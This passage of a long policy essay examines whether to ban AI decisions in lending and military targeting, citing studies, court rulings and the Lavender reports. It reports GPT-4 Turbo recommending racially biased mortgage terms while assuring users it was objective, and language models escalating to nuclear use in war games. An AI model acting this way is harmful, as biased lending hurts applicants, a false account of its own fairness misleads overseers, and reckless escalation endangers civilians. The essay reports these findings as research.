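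The cut-off also means a lender refuses many people it expects to repay. Out of 100 applicants who each have an 11% chance of default, about 89 would repay, but the 11 defaults would cost more than the 89 repaid loans earned.

A lender can sometimes charge more instead of refusing a loan. If a repaid loan earned 15, the cut-off would rise to 15/105, or about 14%. But higher payments can push a borrower into default, so this doesn't work for everyone.

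### How a noisy score refuses good borrowers

Suppose the software's estimate is three percentage points too high half the time and three points too low the other half. A borrower with a true risk of 2% gets a loan either way. A borrower with a true risk of 8% gets an estimate of 5% or 11%, so the bank refuses her half the time. Of 100 borrowers like her, the bank refuses about 50, and 46 of those would have repaid.

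These mistakes cost the bank an expected profit of only 2 on each of the 50, while each borrower loses the whole loan. So the bank has little reason to pay for a more precise score, even though it would gain something from one.

Noise does the most harm to people with thin credit files, which contain few past loans or payments. Imagine 1,000 such applicants, of whom 800 have a 5% risk and 200 have a 35% risk. If the software can't tell the two groups apart, it gives everyone the average risk of 11%, and the bank refuses all 1,000. The estimate is right on average, but 890 of the people refused would have repaid. With better files, the bank could lend to the 800 safer borrowers and expect to earn 4,000.

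Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because those groups' files contain less useful information rather than because the scoring formula suits them badly. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gap in approval rates. Banning scoring software would not add information to those files. A loan officer could ask for rent receipts or bank statements, but a lender could also feed those into its software.

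### What a ban would remove

Lenders automated credit decisions long before current AI. In 1956, Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded the company that introduced the general-purpose FICO score in 1989. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee many US mortgages, introduced automated underwriting systems to assess applications.

Many scorecards are simple enough to work out by hand. A bank might give 20 points for five years in the same job, subtract 30 for a missed payment and lend to anyone with more than 100. Under a ban on machine learning alone, the bank could keep the scorecard and would lose only the models that improved on it. A ban on all automated scoring would force lenders to replace a decades-old practice. Barring AI from marking national exams in England, by contrast, mostly preserves what exam boards already do.

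There is good evidence about what a lender might lose. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) analysed an experiment in which 140,000 applications for car loans went at random to human underwriters or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit each and defaulted 6.8% less often. If 100 of every 1,000 loans approved by people defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 approved by the algorithm would.

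The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On risky and complex loans, people did much worse, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly steady. This counts against the common proposal to automate easy cases and leave difficult ones to people.

The gap was also wider near thresholds where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. In a discussion of the study, Indarte (2021) asked whether the algorithm did better because it processed information better or because it had better incentives. If incentives explain the difference, a lender could improve its underwriters' incentives without automating. She also asked how far the results apply beyond the experiment.

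Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between automated and traditional lenders, which attract different customers. But the study measures success by the lender's profit. The algorithm's loans carried higher interest rates, so borrowers paid for part of the extra profit. Profit per loan also doesn't show how many good borrowers each side refused, and a lender could raise it by approving only the safest applicants.

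### Whether software discriminates less than loan officers

Researchers who compare interest rates between racial groups must separate discrimination from differences in risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) does this using US mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies take on the risk of default and charge lenders for it according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. If two borrowers match on both measures, differences in default risk can't justify charging one of them more.

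Latino and Black borrowers nevertheless paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk. The researchers estimated the total extra cost at over $450 million a year. The gaps at online lenders were about the same as at traditional lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, but smaller on some mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency.

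The result was less favourable to online lenders than that of the 2019 working paper, in which Bartlett and colleagues reported less price discrimination by algorithms and proposed that removing face-to-face contact could reduce it. They also estimated that discrimination had led lenders to reject between 0.74 million and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but found no discrimination in approvals by online lenders. Even without face-to-face contact, software can charge a group more, for instance if it detects which customers are unlikely to shop around.

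*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data and found a smaller problem in approvals than earlier work had. Differences in risk, such as lower credit scores, explained most of the racial gap in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors that the researchers couldn't observe explained at least part of it. Race-blind underwriting systems also approved minority applicants less often. The remaining gap could still be harmful, because refusing one extra applicant in every 100 because of race would mean 10,000 extra refusals per million applicants.

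*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports gaps in access to loans between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, even when the same loan officer handled both. Lenders that used automated underwriting had smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. These lenders may have differed in other ways too, so automation may not have caused either difference. Still, a regulator that checked only approval rates could miss the gap in cost.

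Better predictions can also widen gaps between racial groups. Suppose an old model estimates an 8% risk of default for each of two borrowers, who pay the same interest rate. A new model correctly estimates 5% for one and 11% for the other, so the first pays less and the second pays more or gets no loan. If one racial group contains more people like the second borrower, the average gap between the groups grows.

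*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. This could happen because a flexible model finds real patterns in risk that a simple one misses, or because it infers a borrower's race from other data and uses that. The researchers attributed most of the difference to flexibility, so keeping race out of the data wouldn't have prevented it.

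The researchers reported in a VoxEU summary that machine learning increased inequality in the rates offered to approved borrowers, but helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages. The thin-file example shows how approvals could rise. If a model can pick out the 800 safer borrowers among the 1,000, they get loans that the old model would have denied to the whole group. A ban justified by the higher rates would also take away those loans.

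### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Most of this evidence concerns models that learned to predict default from past loans. A general-purpose language model isn't trained specifically for this, and details in a file that have nothing to do with repayment can affect its decisions.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each by combining two races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, about twice the effect of a 61-point drop in credit score. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

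The gap was widest for applicants with weak credit. For a Black borrower with a score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years. The researchers found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

Gaps also appeared when the researchers left out the applicant's race, as a real underwriting system might, and instead used names that people associate with Black or white Americans, or cities with larger or smaller Black populations. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo directly whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, it produced an assurance that it relied on objective criteria, which a lender can't use in place of a test.

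When the researchers added an instruction to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. In a separate test on real approved loans, when the researchers withheld the borrower's race, the model's rates showed no racial gap after adjusting for credit risk. A lender should therefore remove names and other clues to race where it can, then test pairs of files that differ only in those details. It should repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model, because an instruction that works on one model may not work on the next.

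Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use off-the-shelf language models to underwrite mortgages directly, and suppliers have since replaced the models in the study. The experiment is weak evidence about the systems lenders now use, but good evidence that a lender needs to test a language model before using it anywhere in the process.

### How a borrower can challenge a refusal

US law gives borrowers a right to reasons for a refusal, whether a person or software made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be more specific than a low score. The lender could cite a recent bankruptcy, for example, which would alert the plumber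 to the mistake.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a way to correct the file. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If she disputes one, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. But neither law requires the lender to reconsider her application after the agency corrects the file. She may have to apply again, and by then someone else may have bought the van.

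A lender can also comply without giving an applicant much to argue with. "Too little credit history" may accurately explain a refusal, but the applicant can't dispute it because nothing in her file is false. A lender that uses a complex model needs a reliable way to work out which facts lowered the score, and a language model that invents a plausible reason afterwards doesn't provide one.

EU law depends more on whether software made the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice treated the credit agency's score as a decision because the bank relied on it heavily. The ruling did not outlaw credit scores. The judges left the German court to determine whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, though they expressed serious doubts that it did.

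In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result. The agency couldn't meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula.

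The judges suggested that the agency might do this by telling her how much the result would have changed with different data. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the agency could still choose one that leaves out a false bankruptcy.

They also limited the trade-secret defence that SCHUFA had used. If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't exclude the customer's right whenever a trade secret is involved.

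| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| When the special duties apply | To refusals by people or software | To solely automated decisions with serious effects, including scores that lenders follow closely |
| What the borrower can learn | The main reasons, and which agency supplied any credit report used | How the system used her data to reach the result |
| What she can do next | Dispute errors in the report | Have wrong data corrected and, where the law allows the automated decision because of a contract or her consent, ask a person to review it |

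The US rules are easier to use because the borrower doesn't first have to prove how much a bank relied on software, but the EU rules go further once they apply. A legislature could combine them by requiring reasons for every refusal and a new decision whenever a correction would have changed the result.

### US rules on unintended discrimination

Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years, and this excludes 30% of Black applicants but 15% of white ones. Even if the bank never considered race, the policy could be illegal under the "effects test" that Regulation B recognised for decades, unless it met a legitimate business need that the bank couldn't reasonably meet as well with a less harmful policy. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability.

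The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test in a rule it issued on 22 April 2026. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule affirmed that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It also restricted programmes that lenders had created for disadvantaged groups. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and Regulation B still covers refusal notices.

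The new version of the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, had already sued in Washington, but they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. By 12 November, the CFPB was urging the judge to uphold it (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*). Written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association brought a second case on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

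Even if the courts strike the rule down, borrowers refused loans in the meantime may get nothing. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that ECOA protects lenders who followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

Other laws still cover some loans. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to housing finance, allows disparate-impact claims. National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and “Unfair Discrimination” Theories* explains that the Federal Trade Commission, which has stopped bringing such claims, considers the wording of ECOA different. The Department of Housing and Urban Development published a proposal on its own disparate-impact rules in January (Federal Register, 2026), but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the act. State law may also help. Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA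 Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that attorneys general from 14 states announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections, including in lending.

A mortgage applicant may therefore still have a federal claim that a plumber borrowing to buy a van does not. This difference matters particularly for software, because a model that never receives an applicant's race can disadvantage a racial group without anyone intending it. The CFPB notes that in May 2026 it also removed prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, which will make it harder for regulators to detect unequal treatment in those loans. A US legislature that permitted automated lending under conditions would need to write the fairness test into the law instead of relying on the existing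 rules.

### Applying the five checks

Accuracy gives the least support for a ban. Loan officers and software both try to predict repayment, the outcome is measurable, and software did better in the best experiment. A lender should still check its model by approving a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse.

The evidence on fairness is mixed, but it doesn't show that returning to human decisions would help. Because no lender can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, a regulator should specify which gaps it will examine, including gaps in interest rates as well as approvals. For applicants with little credit history, the better remedy is more information, such as a record of rent payments.

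Applicants can contest a refusal only if the lender keeps the data and the model it used, and someone has the power to reopen the decision. A loan applicant can wait a few weeks for a correction more easily than a university applicant can, though a family buying a house may lose it if the correction comes late.

A human reviewer is most useful close to the cut-off. At a 10% risk of default, the bank expects to earn nothing whether it lends or not. If a reviewer could find out for certain who would repay, the bank would earn an average of 9 per applicant. At a 1% risk, the bank already expects to earn 9, and that certainty would add only 0.9. No reviewer is perfect, and the car-loan experiment suggests that underwriters do badly on risky loans. So the reviewer should look for facts that the model lacks instead of reassessing the same file.

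Lenders race to adopt better models. Suppose 900 borrowers have a 5% risk of default and 100 have a 35% risk. Bank B can't tell them apart, but it makes an expected profit of 2,000 by lending to them all. Bank A then buys a better model and attracts the 900 with lower rates. Bank B is left with the other 100 and would lose an expected 2,500 by lending to them, so it has to improve its own model or stop lending. But the 900 safer borrowers pay less, so the race doesn't leave everyone worse off. A ban would make more sense if lenders were competing to give instant answers with less accurate software.

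The case for a ban is weaker for loans than for exams or military targeting. An exam rewards what a candidate has done, while a lender has to forecast repayment whether a person or an AI decides. A wrongly approved loan doesn't normally take another applicant's place, and a lender can reverse a refusal, but an army can't reverse a strike.

The case for a ban is strongest when a general-purpose language model would refuse loan applicants on its own. The lender would have little evidence that the model is accurate, the model's decisions may be affected by an applicant's name, and the lender would have no dependable way to give the real reasons for a refusal. A regulator could forbid this use until a lender passes tests on all three. Regulators also have good reason to stop one agency's score from deciding applications at every bank, because a single error could then get a borrower refused everywhere.

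A narrower rule could let software approve loans alone but require a person to check for missing or false information before a refusal. This suits loans, but it would be unfair in an entrance test, where approving one candidate shuts out another. The drawback is the cost of staff time. A bank that refuses 400 of every 1,000 applicants would need 200 hours to review those refusals at 30 minutes each. It might pass that cost on to borrowers or stop inviting risky people to apply. The rule would require much less work if it covered only applicants near the cut-off, those with little credit history and those who dispute a fact. It would still cover the plumber, who could dispute the bankruptcy she never had once her refusal notice mentioned it.

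## Working through the checks for military targeting

Unlike a refused borrower, a shopkeeper whom an army mistakes for a fighter gets no notice that might reveal the mistake. Safeguards have to work before an attack, so a rule has to specify which parts of the decision people must still make.

### Four steps to a strike

Armies call the sequence that leads to an attack a "kill chain". For drafting a rule, it helps to divide it into four steps.

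| Step | What happens | What software can do | What a strict ban would reserve for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The army notices a possible target | Search video, radar and phone records | Nothing |
| Nominating | A person, vehicle or building goes on a list of proposed targets | Rank people by how closely they resemble known fighters | Putting a human being on the list |
| Approving | Someone decides that an attack is lawful and worthwhile | Estimate the harm to civilians, or give the approval itself | Every approval |
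| Striking | The weapon reaches the target and detonates | Steer the weapon, or pick a target on arrival | The choice of target, and the power to cancel while there is still contact |

A narrower ban would reserve only the approval of targets for humans. The strict version also bars AI systems from nominating people as targets, because an officer who receives a long list may approve it almost automatically.

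Decision-support software helps people find, nominate or approve targets but does not carry out the strike. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself after someone activates it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A remotely operated drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator chooses the target and the time and place of the attack.

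Autonomous weapons don't have to use AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* notes that critics consider the US definition broad enough to include naval mines. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support software, even if officers approved every name the software produced. In *Defining Autonomy*, two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, propose extending the definition to software that selects targets and directs weapons. They want the United States to use more autonomy, so it isn't only critics of these weapons who find the current definition too narrow.

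Jamming makes the last step hard to regulate. Most drones need a radio link to their operators, and an enemy who cuts it can make them useless. Suppose an operator picks out a tank and software steers the drone to it after the link fails. This would break a rule requiring human control until impact, but not a rule requiring the operator to choose the particular tank beforehand. The second rule would still forbid the drone from looking for another target if it lost the first.

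### What a 1% error rate does in a large population

Suppose an army monitors 1,000,000 people, of whom 2%, or 20,000, are combatants. Its software correctly flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of the 980,000 civilians. It therefore flags 18,000 combatants and 9,800 civilians, so about 35% of the 27,800 people it flags are civilians.

The supplier could truthfully call this software 98.8% accurate, because it is wrong about only 11,800 people in a million, counting the 2,000 combatants it misses. A commander needs to know the civilian share of the list instead. If *b* is the share of the population who are combatants, *c* the share of combatants the software catches and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then:

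civilian share of the list = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*)

In a quieter area where only 0.5% of people are combatants, the same software would produce a list that was 69% civilian. A test in one district is therefore a poor guide to another, even if the software works equally well in both.

Pressure for more targets has a similar effect. Suppose the army lowers the cut-off, so that the software flags 95% of combatants and 3% of civilians. In the original population, this adds 1,000 combatants and 19,600 civilians to the list, which grows to 48,400 people, 61% of them civilians.

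Independent evidence can remove most of these errors. If an analyst with a separate source confirms 90% of the combatants on the original list and wrongly confirms 1% of the civilians, 16,200 combatants and 98 civilians remain, so the civilian share falls to 0.6%. But the second source must be independent of the first. If the software flagged a man because he bought a fighter's old phone, an analyst who consults the same phone records will probably repeat the mistake.

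### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for attack. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers alleged in interviews with him that Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male.

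The army denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

In both accounts, Lavender exists and analysts used it. The accounts differ on whether it nominated people, and the public evidence doesn't settle how it produced its output, how many strikes followed or how carefully officers checked. The Guardian also reported on a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups. The talk makes a blanket denial harder to accept, but it doesn't prove what Lavender did later that year. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* lists Lavender as a deployed system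 based on public information, so it doesn't independently confirm the officers' account.

If that account is right, checking the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Checking only each person's sex would have left many errors. In the invented population, if half of the wrongly flagged civilians were female and all the combatants were male, the check would remove 4,900 civilians and leave 4,900, who would make up 21% of the remaining list.

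The officers also said that the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people on the list were not affiliated with Hamas. But Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and working for its civilian administration does not by itself make someone a combatant, so the share of civilians on the list could have been higher than 10%.

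A ban on decisions made by AI alone would probably not have covered Lavender on either account, since an officer gave the approval. A ban that also included scores people normally follow would cover it if the officers' account is right. The SCHUFA ruling also depended on how closely people followed a score, but in that case a court could examine the lender's practice. For a secret targeting system, the rule itself has to give an inspector access to the records.

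### Military uses in 2026

The United States has made AI a regular part of targeting. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary gave formal long-term programme status to the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting. In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that US forces may have to adopt fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which can be consistent with the doctrine because the doctrine describes the future.

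The same report mentions a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. It doesn't say that AI chose the target, so the strike is not evidence of an AI error.

Outsiders rarely see how the Pentagon develops these systems. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and that three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the military can't learn a system's error rate in combat without monitoring it.

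In Ukraine, software already helps drones recognise targets and navigate. It is less clear how often weapons choose their own targets. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that performs the whole mission alone, and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. In November, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV cited activists as saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few places but not widely. Footage of a strike can't show whether a person or software picked the target, because the drone looks the same either way.

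### Whether officers would catch the errors

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simulated military task. Participants identified aeroplanes as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among people who knew more.

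The study doesn't prove that a short AI course would make army officers more deferential, because it compared different people instead of training the same ones. The participants were also members of the public who were in no danger, had no superior officer and faced no consequences for a mistake. The study is better evidence that knowledge of AI affects deference than of how often a real command would approve a wrong target.

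In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to respond. A Defense Science Board task force later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the system.

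The base rate of real threats was also very low. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real threats. A crew that had seen only correct warnings in training would have been badly prepared for those false alarms.

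### Language models in war games

Some military software now recommends courses of action instead of individual targets. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how five language models might behave in a crisis. They had eight copies of the same model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. They report that all five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to build up their forces, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

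Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

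The models may have played to win a game they recognised as fictional, in which a nuclear strike kills nobody. They also had no generals, allies or voters to restrain them. The results depend on the available moves and the instructions, so the 95% figure is not the probability that a government using these models would start a nuclear war. A high rate of escalation also needs to be compared with a human baseline. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in an invented US–China crisis and found considerable agreement overall, but marked differences over particular actions.

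These studies are a good reason to test a model's advice under time pressure before showing it to a leader. They provide little evidence about software that identifies tanks. Even extensive testing may not reveal whether advice on going to war is right. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (*Integrators at War*, 2025) point out that nobody can find out what would have happened if a government had decided differently. For example, a government that attacks because software predicts an invasion can't find out whether the invasion would have happened.

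### How speed could cause accidental escalation

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* describes an armed system on a tense border that misclassifies warning shots as an attack and returns fire. If the other side has a similar system and each takes two seconds to respond, they could exchange 30 volleys in a minute. If an officer needs three minutes to work out what happened and call her counterpart, people may have died on both sides by then, and each government may believe that the other attacked first.

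Financial markets had a similar problem on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. A five-second pause on a Chicago futures exchange helped to stop the fall. The military analyst Paul Scharre has warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons interact too fast for people to intervene. Nobody could pause both armies the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone.

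Speed also puts pressure on the decisions people still make. A commander who thinks an enemy can destroy her missiles within five minutes has a reason to fire early or let software respond. Automating only the defence can sometimes relieve that pressure. If software shoots down the first incoming missiles, the government loses less and has more time to find out whether the attack was deliberate.

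### The case for prohibitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* describes the two kinds as unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user can't adequately foresee or control, and weapons that directly target people.

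The argument about unpredictability follows from existing law. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Suppose a commander releases a weapon to find army lorries anywhere in a town over the next six hours. The weapon might hit a lorry at a depot or one beside a school bus, and she can't properly weigh the civilian harm if she doesn't know which.

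Restrictions can reduce this uncertainty. A commander has much less to guess about if the weapon searches one square kilometre of empty desert for ten minutes. The ICRC's recommendations therefore include limits on the kind of target, the area and the duration.

People are harder to classify than vehicles. A tank usually remains a military target, but a soldier becomes protected when she surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Software might eventually recognise surrender reliably, which would weaken this argument. The ICRC also holds that people should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. That objection would apply even if the software made fewer mistakes than soldiers, much as Susienka's objection would in a courtroom.

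### The case against prohibitions

Supporters of these weapons argue that machines may be more precise and less likely to panic. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier might shoot. People do make terrible mistakes under pressure. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

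That case supports giving crews a machine that checks their judgement. It doesn't show that the machine should have fired, since the same computer could have misidentified a different plane. Precision can also mean either hitting the chosen target or choosing the right one. A missile can hit the right window and kill the wrong man because someone put the wrong name on the list. Arkin's argument depends on comparing how well people and software choose human targets, but there seems to be no public comparison close in quality to the bail studies.

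The claim that missile defence needs speed is much stronger. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and it could be sunk if a person had to approve each shot. But this only supports letting software fire at missiles, not at people. A rule can make an exception for defending a ship or base against incoming weapons, as long as a person supervises the system and can switch it off. The loss of the Tornado shows why the exception should be narrower where friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

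Opponents of a treaty also argue that existing law is enough. That law does apply to autonomous weapons, and Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Müller and colleagues doubt that such a check can be conclusive for AI systems that advise on going to war, because developers can't fully determine in advance how these systems will behave. The general rules also don't specify how much a commander must know about where an autonomous weapon will strike, or how long the weapon may search. A court could judge an attack under existing law, but a rule that specified both would give commanders clearer guidance beforehand.

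### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy. It does not prohibit autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

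Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the directive has never clearly defined that phrase. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon, and then let it choose its targets. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each target.

Senior Pentagon officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exempt systems include supervised ones that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden attacks. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the value of these reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of unsuccessful attempts to learn how the Pentagon was carrying out the reviews.

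A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Annual reviews could help the policy keep up with software, but a policy does little to bind the Pentagon in advance if the Pentagon can rewrite it each year.

Congress could make parts of it harder to change. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

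### The UN votes and the Geneva talks

Most governments want international rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, with three against and 15 abstaining, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Excélsior reports that on 29 October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution urging negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China and Iran.

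These resolutions can't bind the states that build the weapons. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a future instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the text's statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. It also reported that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An investigator would need these properties to work out why a weapon struck the wrong person.

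The convention's review conference ended on 21 November. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

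The outcome goes further than another agreement to talk because it requires the experts to develop an instrument. But it restricts no weapons in the meantime, and the consensus rule will still apply in 2028.

### Human control of nuclear launch

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He was right. The satellites had detected reflected sunlight, which the system misidentified as launches. A system designed to launch automatically on such a warning would have done so unless its designers had anticipated that error.

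The one strategic advantage of an automatic launch system is that it could deter an enemy who believes a surprise attack on the leadership would prevent retaliation. But a government can protect its ability to retaliate by giving more than one person the authority to launch, without letting software decide. The possible gain from automation is small compared with the harm one false alarm could do.

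Governments agree more on human control of nuclear weapons than on other military uses of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. OKDiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026) reports that 118 countries backed a General Assembly resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command, with nine against and 44 abstaining. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. A president could still act on a false AI warning within minutes, so a rule on launch should also require evidence from a separate source.

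### Which uses pass the checks

Accuracy is hard to establish because the army may never learn whether the people it killed were fighters. If it counts every dead man as a combatant, its software will look almost perfect. The army should test the software on people whose status it already knows, in the area where it plans to fight, and report what share of the people the software lists are civilians. It should repeat the test when the enemy adapts.

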